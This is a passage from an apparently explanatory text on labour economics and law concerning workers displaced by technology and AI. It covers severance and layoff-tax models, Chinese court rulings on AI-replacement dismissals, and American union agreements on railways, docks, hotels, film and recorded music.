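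If a law requires $15,000 in severance, the handler in effect pays for it in advance under Lazear's contract. The handler accepts $15,000 less in the first year and receives $15,000 more in the second if kept on. A handler who stays earns $45,000 and then $75,000, for the original total of $120,000. A dismissed handler receives $45,000, then the severance, then $45,000 elsewhere. The total is $105,000, the same as without the law. The insurer has to pay the extra $15,000 at the end of the first year whether or not it keeps the handler, so the payment no longer affects its choice.

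Blanchard and Tirole start from workers' desire for insurance against losing their jobs, which arises because workers dislike risk more than firms do. Here, a state benefit of $15,000 would fully make up the handler's loss. If the state raises the money from all employers, the insurer ignores that cost. If the software costs $50,000 a year, the insurer saves $10,000 by switching, while the fund pays out $15,000. The switch wastes $5,000, because the handler now produces $45,000 elsewhere but could have saved the insurer $50,000 by staying.

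With a layoff tax of $15,000, replacing the handler would cost the insurer $65,000 and keeping them would cost $60,000, so the insurer keeps them. If the software costs only $30,000, the insurer replaces the handler even after paying the tax. It should do so, because the handler's work elsewhere is worth $45,000, more than the software costs. The table shows what the insurer does in each case.

| Yearly cost of the software | No charge for layoffs | $15,000 severance, with wages adjusted as Lazear describes | $15,000 layoff tax | Choice that produces more overall |
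|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Replaces the handler | Replaces | Replaces | Replacing, by $15,000 |
| $50,000 | Replaces | Replaces | Keeps | Keeping, by $5,000 |
| $65,000 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeping, by $20,000 |

The insurer and the handler cannot cancel the tax by contract in the same way, because the money goes to a third party. If they pretended that the handler had resigned, the insurer would save a $15,000 tax but the handler would lose a $15,000 benefit, so they would gain nothing between them. If the tax were higher than the benefit, they would have a reason to cheat. The insurer can still pass on the average cost. If it expects to lay off one handler in ten each year, the tax costs it $1,500 per handler per year, and in a competitive market it will offer new recruits roughly that much less. A layoff tax can therefore improve the decision about whom to dismiss without making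 shareholders pay for the benefits.

### Where the two arguments fail

Lazear's contract works only if starting wages can fall, which a minimum wage or union pay scale may prevent. The worker must be able to live on $45,000 in the first year and trust the employer to pay $75,000 in the second, when it will have an incentive to find grounds to dismiss them for cause. The argument covers only people hired after the law, since an employer cannot cut wages it has already paid. Existing staff therefore gain from a new severance law, especially if nobody expected the technology when they were hired.

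Lazear thought these conditions often failed, and tested this with data from 22 countries from 1956 to 1984. He estimated that requiring three months' severance for workers with ten years' service, where none had been required before, would reduce the share of people in work by about 1 percent. Later economists corrected errors in his data and found that the estimate did not hold up. Italy provided a cleaner test in 1990, when it extended compensation for unfair dismissal to small firms. Marco Leonardi and Giovanni Pica found that wages there fell by only 0.1 to 0.4 percent on average. The drop came from lower starting pay for people who changed employers, while those who stayed lost nothing.

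Blanchard and Tirole attach several conditions to their result. The firm must be able to pay the tax, but firms that lay off many people are often short of money. If they cannot pay it in full, a general payroll tax has to cover part of the benefits. Workers who know that dismissal is expensive may also demand higher wages, which is another reason to set the tax below the full cost. Full insurance is a problem if it makes people search less for work, and the Swedish finding that severance pay lengthened time out of work, while notice shortened it, suggests that some people do search less.

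A layoff tax can also discourage firms from hiring workers they might later have to dismiss. From 1987 to 2008 France tried to protect older workers by taxing firms that laid them off, through the Delalande contribution. In 1992 the government exempted workers who had been over 50 when hired, and unemployed people over 50 then found jobs faster relative to slightly younger ones. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Béatrice Sédillot found much weaker evidence that the tax had prevented layoffs than that it had discouraged hiring.

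The example also counts only one year of the insurer's savings against a single charge. If the job would have lasted ten years, saving $10,000 a year would repay the $15,000 charge within 18 months, and the insurer would replace the handler. The charge would have to match benefits paid for as long as the worker's loss lasts, but unemployment benefits usually stop within months, while the lower earnings continue for years.

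### When a machine is not a lawful reason

The rules described so far let an employer dismiss anyone as long as it pays. Most rich countries outside the United States also require a valid reason, but they generally accept new technology as one. French law lists technological change among the economic grounds for dismissal. German courts rarely question the business decision behind a job cut, but they ask whether the worker could have filled another vacancy, if necessary after reasonable retraining. A Spanish court in Las Palmas was stricter in 2019. It ruled that a company had unfairly dismissed an administrative worker whose tasks it had given to software, because automating to save on wages did not justify the dismissal.

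Chinese courts and arbitrators have gone furthest in limiting dismissals of workers displaced by technology. China's Labour Contract Law allows dismissal only on listed grounds. Article 40(3) allows it when a major change in the "objective circumstances" behind the contract makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides have tried and failed to agree on new terms. The employer must give 30 days' notice or a month's pay, plus severance of roughly a month's pay per year of service. A worker dismissed unlawfully can ask for the job back or take double severance. Replacement by AI has raised the question of whether an employer's own decision to buy a technology counts as an objective change.

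The first widely reported case involved a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand for a Beijing technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated, AI-driven collection and closed his department, and late that year it dismissed him under Article 40(3). Liu won at arbitration and in two courts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Beijing's guidelines limit "objective circumstances" to changes the parties could not have foreseen, such as natural disasters or a relocation forced by new policy. The arbitrators and judges held that adopting AI was the company's own commercial decision, that the company should have expected its effects on staffing, and that dismissing Liu shifted an ordinary business risk onto him. The company also failed to show that it had discussed new terms with him.

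Liu, who had more than 15 years' service, had asked for double severance. The standard formula gives roughly 30 months' pay for that length of service, far more than the New Jersey or British formulas would.

The second case came from Hangzhou, a centre of the Chinese AI industry. Zhou joined a technology company there in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, checking the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When language models took over his work, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, and he refused. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the company then ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan. Zhou sought more through arbitration and won. The company lost in the district court and again on appeal.

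The Hangzhou judges reasoned much as the Beijing arbitrators had, but the pay cut gave them a second ground. They found that a job at 40 percent less pay was not a reasonable offer, so the company had made no real attempt to agree on new terms. According to Chen and Qin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*, the court advised employers to retrain people for more advanced work first and, if they had to move staff, to make a reasonable offer and cover any added commuting or housing costs.

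Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan. The published accounts don't make clear whether this was in addition to the company's offer, although if it wasn't, Zhou fought for a year to get less than he had turned down. If the company paid both, the total was about 23 months of his salary. An employer whose software costs little would recover that in saved salary in about two years.

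*公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿*, a Chinese newspaper report (许, 2026), describes the case of a graphic designer in Guangzhou, surnamed Wei. His employer abolished his post after introducing AI drawing tools and paid him about 41,000 yuan. Arbitrators found the dismissal lawful, but Wei won in court. The company still employed designers with broader duties, and it had neither trained Wei for that work nor seriously discussed a move. The courts ordered it to pay about 35,000 yuan more, roughly the second half of double severance.

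### How far the Chinese rulings reach

The Hangzhou decision is narrower than the general ban reported in Swezey's *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026). In the Guangzhou case, the judge, Chen Shiyuan, said that courts could not apply one answer to every AI replacement. According to *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (工人日报 [Workers' Daily], 2026), courts should ask whether the technology has replaced a particular job in a particular industry to a degree that the employer could not resist, foresee or reasonably control. They should also ask whether the work has disappeared permanently and whether training or a transfer could have saved the contract. An employer that trains workers and offers them comparable jobs might therefore pass this test.

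Other courts accept the employers' argument. Legal60's *AI-Driven Structural Layoffs in China* lists courts in Shanghai, Tianjin and Handan that have treated technological replacement as a possible change in objective circumstances, and courts in Beijing, Guangzhou and Kunshan that have not. Even in Beijing, a different appeal court described automated parking payment as progress that saved labour overall, although some workers would lose their jobs.

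Article 41 of the same law also allows mass layoffs for "major technological innovation", generally when a firm cuts at least 20 people or a tenth of its staff. The firm must first try changing contracts, consult the union or staff, and report to the labour authorities. A company may therefore break the law by replacing one map collector but not by replacing two hundred, if it follows these steps. None of the three cases tested this provision.

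The rulings also do not bind other courts. China Justice Observer's *What Do SPC's Typical Cases Do?* (2021) explains that China's Supreme People's Court has a statutory power to issue "guiding cases", which a former judge quoted by the Supreme People's Court Monitor calls binding in practice. The Hangzhou and Beijing decisions are "typical cases", a weaker category, and a city court and a city labour bureau published them. Typical cases offer judges guidance but are not legally binding precedents, according to the National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They probably carry most weight locally. The intermediate court that ruled in the Hangzhou case also hears appeals from the city's district courts, which gives them a reason to follow its ruling that a court in Tianjin does not have.

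In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 points of guidance on AI disputes. Its summary, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), covers harm caused by AI, intellectual property, court procedure and crime, but lists nothing on dismissal. The court said it had left out matters on which agreement was still difficult.

The authorities also chose which cases to publicise, so three wins are weak evidence of how displaced workers usually fare. Employers may ignore the rule when a worker is unlikely to sue. Eli Friedman, a Cornell professor who studies Chinese labour, told NPR that the state has neither the capacity nor much interest in rigorously enforcing its labour laws (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026). Zhou won his case but did not get his old job back. He is 35, an age many Chinese technology companies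 consider too old to hire.

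## Union contracts that traded new machines for guarantees

American law would not have helped Liu or Zhou, because employers in the United States can generally dismiss anyone whose work a machine does more cheaply. American workers who won protection against machines mostly did so through their unions, which could offer to give up contract rules in return. Many contracts had rules that made new methods pointless, such as a minimum crew size, a limit on the weight of a load, or a ban on moving work to another town.

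Suppose a contract requires eight men on a job that four could do with a new machine, and each man costs $6,000 a year. The machine saves nothing while the rule stands, but if the union gives up the rule, the employer saves $24,000 a year, less the cost of the machine. If the machine costs $4,000 a year, the union could ask for up to $20,000 a year in return, and the employer would be no worse off. The money might go to the four unneeded men as guaranteed wages, severance or early pensions. How much the union gets depends on how long it could have defended the rule and what a strike would cost the employer.

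Unlike a notice law, such a contract lets the two sides bargain over the savings themselves.

### The railway agreement of 1936

On the railways, a federal law blocked change. In 1933 Congress wanted railways to save money by sharing stations, repair shops and offices, but it forbade them to cut staff below the May 1933 level by doing so. Joseph Eastman, the federal official in charge, wanted to bring the six railways serving Cedar Rapids, Iowa, into one terminal, closing two passenger stations and four freight depots. Because the law protected staff, the railways had little to gain from such consolidations, and Time magazine reported in 1936 that almost none had taken place.

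The unions then backed a bill in Congress with compensation terms that the railways hated. President Roosevelt wrote to both sides in March 1936, urging them to settle the matter themselves. On 21 May most of the large railways and 20 of the 21 main unions signed the Washington Job Protection Agreement. Griffin (2017), in *The Small Book of Railroad Employee Protections*, sets out how it worked when two or more railways combined facilities:

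1. The railways gave the workers at least 90 days' written notice.
2. They negotiated an "implementing agreement" with the unions, which settled who would fill the remaining jobs and how to merge the seniority lists that determined the order of layoffs. If the talks failed, either side could take the dispute to binding arbitration.
3. A worker who kept a job but earned less received the difference for up to five years.
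4. A worker who lost a job chose between a monthly allowance of 60 percent of former pay and a single lump sum.
5. A worker who had to move received moving costs and compensation for any loss on the sale of a home.

Workers also received the allowance if they lost their jobs indirectly, when a more senior colleague whose job had been eliminated took theirs. How long it lasted depended on their length of service, according to the schedule reproduced in the *September 25, 1964 Agreement* from the machinists' union (IAM).

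| Length of service | Allowance of 60 percent lasts | Total, in months of former pay | Lump sum instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 years | 6 months | 3.6 | 3 months' pay |
| 2 to 3 years | 12 months | 7.2 | 6 months' pay |
| 3 to 5 years | 18 months | 10.8 | 9 months' pay |
| 5 to 10 years | 36 months | 21.6 | 12 months' pay |
| 10 to 15 years | 48 months | 28.8 | 12 months' pay |
| 15 years or more | 60 months | 36 | 12 months' pay |

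On this scale, a claims handler with 20 years' service and a salary of $60,000 would get $3,000 a month for five years, or $180,000, compared with about $23,000 under New Jersey's severance law. The allowance stopped if the worker refused a comparable job from the railway that did not require moving home. Wages from another railway could reduce it, but wages from outside the industry did not. For long-serving workers, the lump sum was a poor choice unless they needed the money immediately or doubted that the railway would survive.

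The agreement applied only to mergers and shared facilities, although *Time* described it as covering people displaced by technological improvements. A railway that bought a labour-saving machine and cut its own staff owed them nothing under it.

### A condition of every merger

The agreement bound only the railways that signed it, and some large southern ones held out until 1939 or 1940. But railways needed approval from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, to merge or to lease one another's lines, and the commission began to make the Washington terms a condition of approval.

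In 1938 the commission required protection for workers affected by a lease between two bankrupt companies in the Rock Island system. The lease would put 49 people out of work and move 20 more from Texas to Chicago. The commission expected the lease to save at least $500,000 over five years and estimated that protecting the workers would cost $290,000. The workers would receive up to 58 percent of the savings for five years, after which the companies would keep all of them. The companies' trustees objected that the workers' losses were a private matter, outside the regulator's duty to protect the public interest. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1939. It noted that about three-quarters of the savings from railway consolidation came at the expense of labour, and reasoned that a national policy of consolidation was more likely to succeed if workers were treated fairly.

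Congress made protection compulsory in 1940. The law required that, for four years after the commission approved a merger, the railway's employees should not be "in a worse position with respect to their employment". The unions later argued that these words banned layoffs during that period. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the law required only compensation, so railways could dismiss workers as long as they paid them.

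Federal agencies raised the payments over the following decades. In 1944 the commission increased the monthly allowance to full former pay, but began subtracting outside earnings and unemployment benefits. When Amtrak took over passenger trains in 1971, the Labor Department extended the maximum payment period to six years. The commission combined the best of these terms in 1979, in a case about two small dockside railways in New York. Under the resulting New York Dock conditions, workers were entitled to up to six years of full pay, and the railways had to reach an implementing agreement, by arbitration if necessary, before combining their staff.

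Merger protections then became a way around union contracts. In 1986 the railway company CSX decided to close its repair shop in Waycross, Georgia, and move the work to Kentucky. About half the Waycross workers had a guarantee from an earlier merger, in 1966, that they would keep their income until they left the company. An arbitrator ruled that these workers could keep their guarantee without moving. The commission overruled him because the guarantee was an obstacle to a merger it had approved. An appeals court sided with the workers, but in 1991 the Supreme Court decided that an approved merger could override union contracts where necessary. Griffin, a lawyer who has spent his career on the unions' side, complains that employers and regulators had turned the protections into "a sword". He has a point, because the unions had accepted mergers in 1936 in return for protections, and fifty years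 later the commission was using that agreement to cancel guarantees they had not given up.

### Railway guarantees against machines

By the 1950s machines were a greater threat to railway workers than mergers. Diesel locomotives needed far less repair than steam engines, and between 1955 and 1962 the number of repair-shop workers on the large railways fell from over 256,000 to about 149,000. In 1964 a board appointed by President Johnson recommended extending the Washington benefits to changes within a single railway. In September the shop unions and the railways agreed a contract that covers new technology, contracting out, leased equipment and the transfer or closure of facilities. It requires 60 days' notice, or 90 if workers have to move.

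Members of five other unions, including clerks, signalmen and track workers, had lost 42 percent of their jobs in the same seven years. A second board advised these unions to take the same deal. It accepted that railways had to modernise, but thought the cost should not be "paid completely, or even principally, by the employees" with long service. The unions and the railways went further than the board had suggested in their agreement of 7 February 1965. Nearly every regular worker with two years' service by October 1964 was guaranteed a job or its pay until he retired, died, quit or gave cause for dismissal. In exchange, the railways could introduce new technology and move work and workers anywhere on their lines. A worker who refused an available post lost the guarantee.

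A lifetime guarantee costs the employer less each year as the workers it covers leave, and the cost falls faster when turnover is higher. Turnover among AT&T's operators reached 40 percent a year, a rate that would leave only about 8 percent of a protected group after five years. If 5 percent of a railway's protected workers left each year, 77 percent would remain. Lifetime guarantees therefore cost employers least when workers seldom stay, and are most valuable to workers who have built their lives around one employer.

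The 1965 agreement guaranteed nothing to new recruits. By 1996 it covered at most 2.26 percent of the track workers' union. The union persuaded another presidential board to support reopening the agreement, and the contract signed that year extended the guarantee to regular employees who reached ten years' service. Griffin reported that it was still in force in 2017.

### The Pacific longshore agreement of 1960

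In the 1950s, longshoremen on the Pacific coast loaded ships largely by hand, under rules that their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won through repeated strikes. Employers could not make them lift a sling, or rope-held load, of more than 2,100 pounds. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that crews normally had eight men although most jobs needed only two or four at a time, so half the crew often played cards while the other half worked. Another rule could require longshoremen to take goods that arrived at the dock on a pallet off it and then put them back on.

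By 1957 Harry Bridges, the union's leader, thought the union could delay machines but not keep them out. A union inquiry concluded that the union could probably negotiate a contract that let machines in and protected the existing workers. In 1960 the union and the employers' association, the Pacific Maritime Association, signed the resulting *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*.

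Employers gained the right to change methods of work, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". They no longer had to pay for handling cargo twice. Loads could exceed the old limit wherever the method of work had changed. When employers introduced a new method, they had to discuss crew size with the union, but if the talks failed they could use their own figure while an arbitrator considered the dispute. But employers could not increase the burden on an individual worker, and if they put machinery in a ship's hold they still had to keep four men there.

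In return the employers paid into a fund. It started with $1.5 million that they had already contributed, and they added $5 million a year for five and a half years:

$1.5 million + (5.5 × $5 million) = $29 million.

About 10,000 full-time longshoremen worked on the coast in 1966, so the fund came to roughly $2,900 each, or about $530 a year. The actual figure is a little lower, because the fund also covered clerks and men who had retired before that count.

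The fund paid for two main benefits. The first was a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week if new methods reduced a man's work, but not if a fall in trade did. The second was early retirement, with a payment of $7,920 to men over 62. The employers had limited their risk on both. If the fund ran short, the benefits would shrink in proportion, and a strike that broke the agreement could reduce the employers' contributions by up to $13,650 a day.

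Only "fully registered" longshoremen and clerks already on the books in 1960 qualified for the fund. This excluded men with limited registration, known as B-men, who often did the heaviest work in the hold, and casual labourers, who took whatever jobs were left.

Carlsson estimates that the new methods saved the industry and its customers about $200 million over the life of the agreement, nearly seven times what the employers paid. The wage guarantee was hardly needed, because the Vietnam War filled the ports with cargo. In 1966 the fund still held $13 million, about 45 percent of the total, and the union voted to give each full-time longshoreman $1,200. The next contract dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement payment to $13,000.

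The union probably gave up its work rules for too little money, although it could not have known that in 1960. Shipping containers had only just appeared on the coast, and nobody knew how much they would save. A fixed price put all of that risk on the workers. A payment per ton of cargo or a share of the savings would have grown as the savings did.

More than a third of those voting had opposed the agreement. Eric Hoffer, a writer and longshoreman, argued that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited. Longshoremen called the heavier slings "Bridges Loads". In 1971 they began the longest strike in the coast's history, partly because employers were hiring permanent crews for the new container cranes instead of sharing the work through the union's hiring hall. Months later they went back to work on terms close to the original offer.

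### A royalty on coal and a fund at Armour

Coal miners had already won a payment tied to output. In 1946, after the federal government took control of the mines during a strike, the United Mine Workers obtained a royalty of 5 cents on every ton of coal for a welfare fund. By 1952 the royalty was 40 cents. The musicians' union used the same idea when it negotiated a payment on records. John L. Lewis, the miners' leader, welcomed machines because he believed that fewer, well-paid miners were better than many poor ones.

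Unlike a payroll charge, a royalty per ton does not fall when an employer replaces workers. At 40 cents a ton, a miner who produced 7 tons a day, about the average in 1950, brought the fund $2.80 a day. By 1960 the average was close to 13 tons, or about $5.20. The fund used the money for pensions and medical care, and built ten hospitals in the Appalachian coalfields.

The number of soft-coal miners fell from about 416,000 to 169,000 over the same decade. The fund paid miners nothing for losing their jobs. Around 1960, when its income was falling, its trustees cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75 and withdrew medical care from miners who had been out of work for more than a year. Displaced miners were thus among the first to lose a benefit funded by mechanized mining. In 1971 a federal judge found that the trustees had left tens of millions of dollars in accounts that earned no interest,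 at a bank the union owned. The royalty was a sound way to raise money, but its design did not ensure that displaced miners received it.

After closing six plants in 1959, eliminating about 5,000 jobs, the meatpacking company Armour agreed with its two unions that year to try a smaller experiment, an automation fund. Armour contributed one cent for every hundred pounds of meat it shipped, up to a total of $500,000. That was about $100 for each job lost that year, too little for severance, so a committee of company, union and neutral members used the money to study the problem and test remedies.

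The committee's first large test came in 1960, when Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant and dismissed more than 400 people. About 170 asked for retraining. After tests, the committee's advisers judged only about 60 suitable and told the rest that their best chance was casual manual labour. Few of those who finished courses found jobs that used their new skills. Many of the workers had left school early and spent years in one plant, and local employers had plenty of applicants.

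This was only one plant in one city, but a typing course was never likely to lead to jobs that paid as well as a unionised packing plant. The committee and the unions reached the same conclusion, and in 1961 they negotiated 90 days' notice, the right to transfer to other Armour plants and a guaranteed weekly income of $65 while workers waited for a transfer. Transfers kept workers in jobs at similar pay only if they were willing to move and the next plant stayed open.

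### What American employers must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs bargaining in most private firms outside the railways and airlines, which have their own statute. An employer whose workers have chosen a union must negotiate with it in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", but does not have to agree to its demands. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may normally impose its last offer, and the union may strike. The employer can act without negotiating on subjects that fall outside this duty.

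*Fibreboard* (1964) is one of the two Supreme Court decisions that matter most when an employer replaces workers or closes part of its business. A California manufacturer had dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The Court held that the company should have bargained first, and upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay. The company's investment and basic business had not changed, and it had only replaced one group of workers with another to save on labour costs. Justice Stewart agreed with the result but thought the duty to bargain did not cover decisions at the "core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

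In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended a contract with a nursing home over its fee and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. The Court decided that the company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons. Bargaining over such a decision would be required only if the benefit of bargaining to labour relations outweighed the burden on the business. The company did have to bargain over the effects, such as severance and transfers, early enough for the talks to be meaningful. The majority said in a footnote that it took no view on automation.

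If the insurer's claims handlers had a union and the insurer replaced them with a contractor's staff, *Fibreboard* would require the insurer to bargain first. If it bought software instead, the union could insist on bargaining over severance and transfers, but perhaps not over the purchase itself. Buying finished claims from an outside company that processes them with AI falls between these cases, because the company takes over the same work for the same purpose but brings in no replacement workers. A union that wants a guaranteed say has to get it written into a contract while it can still strike.

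### Ports, hotels and film studios

West Coast longshoremen extended their old bargain in 2008 by accepting fully automated terminals. According to the Pacific Maritime Association, the contract acknowledges that robots will replace equipment operators, and gives the union the work of maintaining and repairing the machines. It also guarantees a weekly income to registered workers who cannot find full-time work and meet certain conditions. The employers cite a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as fast at the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach as at the others between 2015 and 2021. This may be because cargo moved to the automated terminals from their neighbours, which would not help the workforce as a whole. *The dockworkers' strike ends for now* (Brice, 2024) reports that driverless cargo vehicles have eliminated hundreds of jobs in California ports.

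The East Coast dockworkers' union had refused to trade new machines for guarantees. Its old contract barred even semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections for workers. In October 2024 the union struck for three days, and its president demanded a complete ban on automation. Rojas (2026), in *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*, reports that the contract that followed bans only cranes that need no human operator. Even a union that could close every major port from Maine to Texas did not win a full ban, which suggests that weaker unions would find it hard to keep machines out altogether.

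Hotel unions have bargained for advance notice and severance pay. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas first negotiated a technology clause in 2018 and strengthened it in 2023. *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract* (Ross) lists six months' notice of new technology, a role in choosing prototypes and suppliers, training for affected workers, and, for those laid off, $2,000 for each year of service and six months of extra health and pension benefits. For anyone earning less than $52,000 a year, $2,000 is more than two weeks' pay. The union's leader, Ted Pappageorge, says the clause also covers AI that eliminates no jobs at first but does so later, as the system improves (Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*). This matters because a company can upgrade software without installing anything new.

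In New York, hotel employers could until recently introduce new technology without the union's agreement. A contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2034 removes that right. Employers must now give 120 days' notice and bargain before any change, according to the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Enhanced job security* (2026). The Real Deal's *Hotel union deal puts cleaners on track for $100K salaries* (2026) reports that the contract covers nearly 30,000 workers at more than 250 hotels. For these hotels, the contract settles whether employers must bargain over automation, which the Supreme Court left unsettled.

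SAG-AFTRA, the film and television actors' union, wanted producers to pay into a fund whenever they used a "synthetic" performer, an AI-generated character that passes for a human actor. The payment would have matched what a real actor would have earned, removing the saving on wages. Actors called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. The studios refused, saying they were not yet using such performers (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

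The contract that members ratified in June 2026 has a weaker rule. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers agree not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must also show that it adds such value compared with a digital replica of a real actor, which they can use only if the actor consents and is paid. They must notify the union and bargain as well. If a producer breaks these rules, an arbitrator may award more than the wages a human would have earned.

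Nobody has defined "significant additional value". SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks the uncertainty will deter studios, since they cannot know what an arbitrator will decide. He also expects each dispute to take about a month, which is expensive for a production with a fixed schedule. Critics within the union think the studios will face little restraint, and point out that actors cannot strike over the issue until 2030 (*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*). The technology changes every few months, so four years is a long time for the union to be unable to strike over it.

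Under both the actors' and the screenwriters' 2026 contracts, a studio that licenses their work to train a commercial AI system must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, including any payment to the people who made the work. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) describes the writers' version. The contracts let the unions ask for a share of what the developer pays the studio but don't entitle them to one.

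### Did these deals only protect insiders?

Carlsson argues that the longshoremen's union agreed to become "a much smaller labor aristocracy". It gave up jobs that the next generation would have held in exchange for money that went to the men already working there. The railway guarantee of 1965 left out new recruits for thirty years. Under these contracts, a firm could abolish any number of jobs if it waited for the workers holding them to leave, and people who might have been hired had no vote.

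One reply is that the jobs would have disappeared anyway. Carlsson concedes that the union may have had no real choice. Employers could have shifted cargo to new ports and inland container depots, and if the union had fought this and lost, it would have had nothing left to bargain with. This is plausible for the docks, but it explains only why the union made a deal, not why it accepted about a seventh of the savings.

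The experience of AT&T's operators offers a better defence, because existing operators lost far more than younger women did. If that pattern is general, a contract that protects existing workers directs money to the group that bears most of the harm. But young people who would have become dockers and miners also lost out, because those jobs paid unusually well for people with little schooling. A young man who found other work may have earned much less for the rest of his life.

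Neither reply justifies leaving out people who were already doing the work. The B-men loaded the same ships as the registered men and faced the same machines. In 1963 the employers and the union struck 82 of the San Francisco B-men off the list, and the men spent years in court without getting their jobs back. The unemployed miners who lost their medical care had been full members of their union. These decisions protected people according to their standing in the union, though some of those with the weakest standing had the most to lose.

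The track workers showed in 1996 that a union can extend a closed guarantee to younger members if it still has bargaining power. But only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Most claims handlers have no contract that keeps the software out, so their employers can introduce it without offering guarantees in return.

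## Levies on record companies and on coal and steel producers

Even a strong union of claims handlers would have little power over the company that makes the software, because that company employs none of them. The American Federation of Musicians solved a similar problem in the 1940s by making record companies pay a royalty to benefit musicians who had lost work to records, most of whom the companies had never employed. In 1951 six European governments signed a treaty that charged every coal and steel producer, not only those cutting jobs, for help to the affected workers.

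### How recordings replaced live players

Cinemas employed orchestras and pianists while films were silent. Films with recorded sound spread after 1927, and within a few years most of the roughly 20,000 musicians in American cinemas had lost that work. Radio stations and jukebox owners then began using records where they might have hired a band.

Musicians had no legal claim to a share of the record business. The Copyright Act of 1909 required payment to composers when somebody recorded their music but gave performers nothing, as the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022) explains in its account of its origins. In 1940 a federal appeals court ruled that performers' rights over a record ended when the company sold it, so a radio station could buy one copy of a dance band's record and play it every day.

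James Petrillo, a former trumpet player from Chicago, became the union's president that year. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) describes his early schemes, which included labelling records "Home Use Only" and pressing disc jockeys to destroy each one after a single play. None of them worked. Petrillo complained that in no other trade did "the workman create the machine which destroys him".

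That complaint also explains the union's bargaining power. Yorkshire's croppers could break shearing frames but had no part in making them. Record companies, however, needed new recordings every month, and union members played on nearly all of them. Cinema pianists who had lost their jobs had no power over the record companies, but session players did.

### The strike against recording, 1942–1944

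On 1 August 1942 Petrillo ordered the union's members to stop making records. They could still play live on the radio, and the union later let them record discs for the armed forces. The country was at war, and a Gallup poll that year found that more than 70 percent of the public wanted the strike to end.

The Justice Department sued the union under antitrust law, but the courts dismissed the case because federal law barred injunctions in labour disputes. When the companies asked the National War Labor Board to order the musicians back to work, the union's lawyers argued that this was not a labour dispute. The board issued the order anyway. Petrillo ignored it, and in October 1944 he turned down a personal appeal from President Roosevelt.

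The companies had stockpiled recordings before the strike, and they tried to make more in Cuba and Mexico. Decca, which had fewer in reserve than its two main rivals, signed in September 1943. Other companies followed and began taking customers from those that had not settled. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until 11 November 1944, partly because they belonged to the same groups as the NBC and CBS radio networks, whose owners feared that broadcasters would have to pay next.

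In February 1943 Petrillo proposed a royalty on each record, which the union would distribute to unemployed musicians. The companies objected most to the union's control of the money and refused to pay into a fund it could spend as it liked, but they eventually agreed to do so.

Accounts of the royalty rate differ. The trust fund's history gives it as 2.5 percent of a company's gross sales. According to Mars, the payment depended on the price of the record. Other histories also describe a scale, from a quarter of a cent on records selling for 35 cents or less to about five cents on the most expensive ones. On a 35-cent record, a quarter of a cent is about 0.7 percent of the price, well below 2.5 percent.

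The lower figures fit the fund's income better. Americans spent more than $400 million on records in 1946 and 1947, and 2.5 percent of even half that sum would have been $5 million. The fund collected about $4.5 million in total from its start in 1943 to its end in 1947. At any of these rates, the royalty was too small to slow record sales. Like the coal miners' royalty, it did not shrink when companies hired fewer people. Proposed taxes on AI use would raise money in much the same way.

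### Why the money paid for free concerts

More than 600 companies paid into the union's Recording and Transcription Fund at its height. The union divided the money among its local branches in proportion to their membership, and the branches hired musicians to play free concerts in parks, schools, hospitals and nursing homes. Some money also went directly to unemployed members. About 45,000 musicians received wages from the fund, an average of $100 each over more than three years.

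The fund was small compared with the losses. If a full-time cinema musician had earned $2,500 a year, $4.5 million would have replaced the wages of 1,800 musicians for one year.

Compensating individual musicians would have meant deciding whose losses records had caused. A cinema pianist dismissed in 1929 had a clear case. A dance-band player in Ohio who got fewer engagements in 1946 might have lost them to jukeboxes or to a change in taste, and no employer's files could show which. Free concerts avoided that problem and replaced the paid live work that records had taken away. They also benefited the public, which probably helped the union, whose strike most people had opposed.

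This method's weakness was that it distributed money according to union membership instead of loss. Jay Berliner, a session musician, argues in Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) that most recipients played music part-time and earned their living in other occupations. He cites a magazine report that $2.08 million, one year's payments in the mid-1950s, went to 179,000 people. The average payment, $11.60, was too small to keep anyone in the profession.

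### An independent trust, and a revolt by the players

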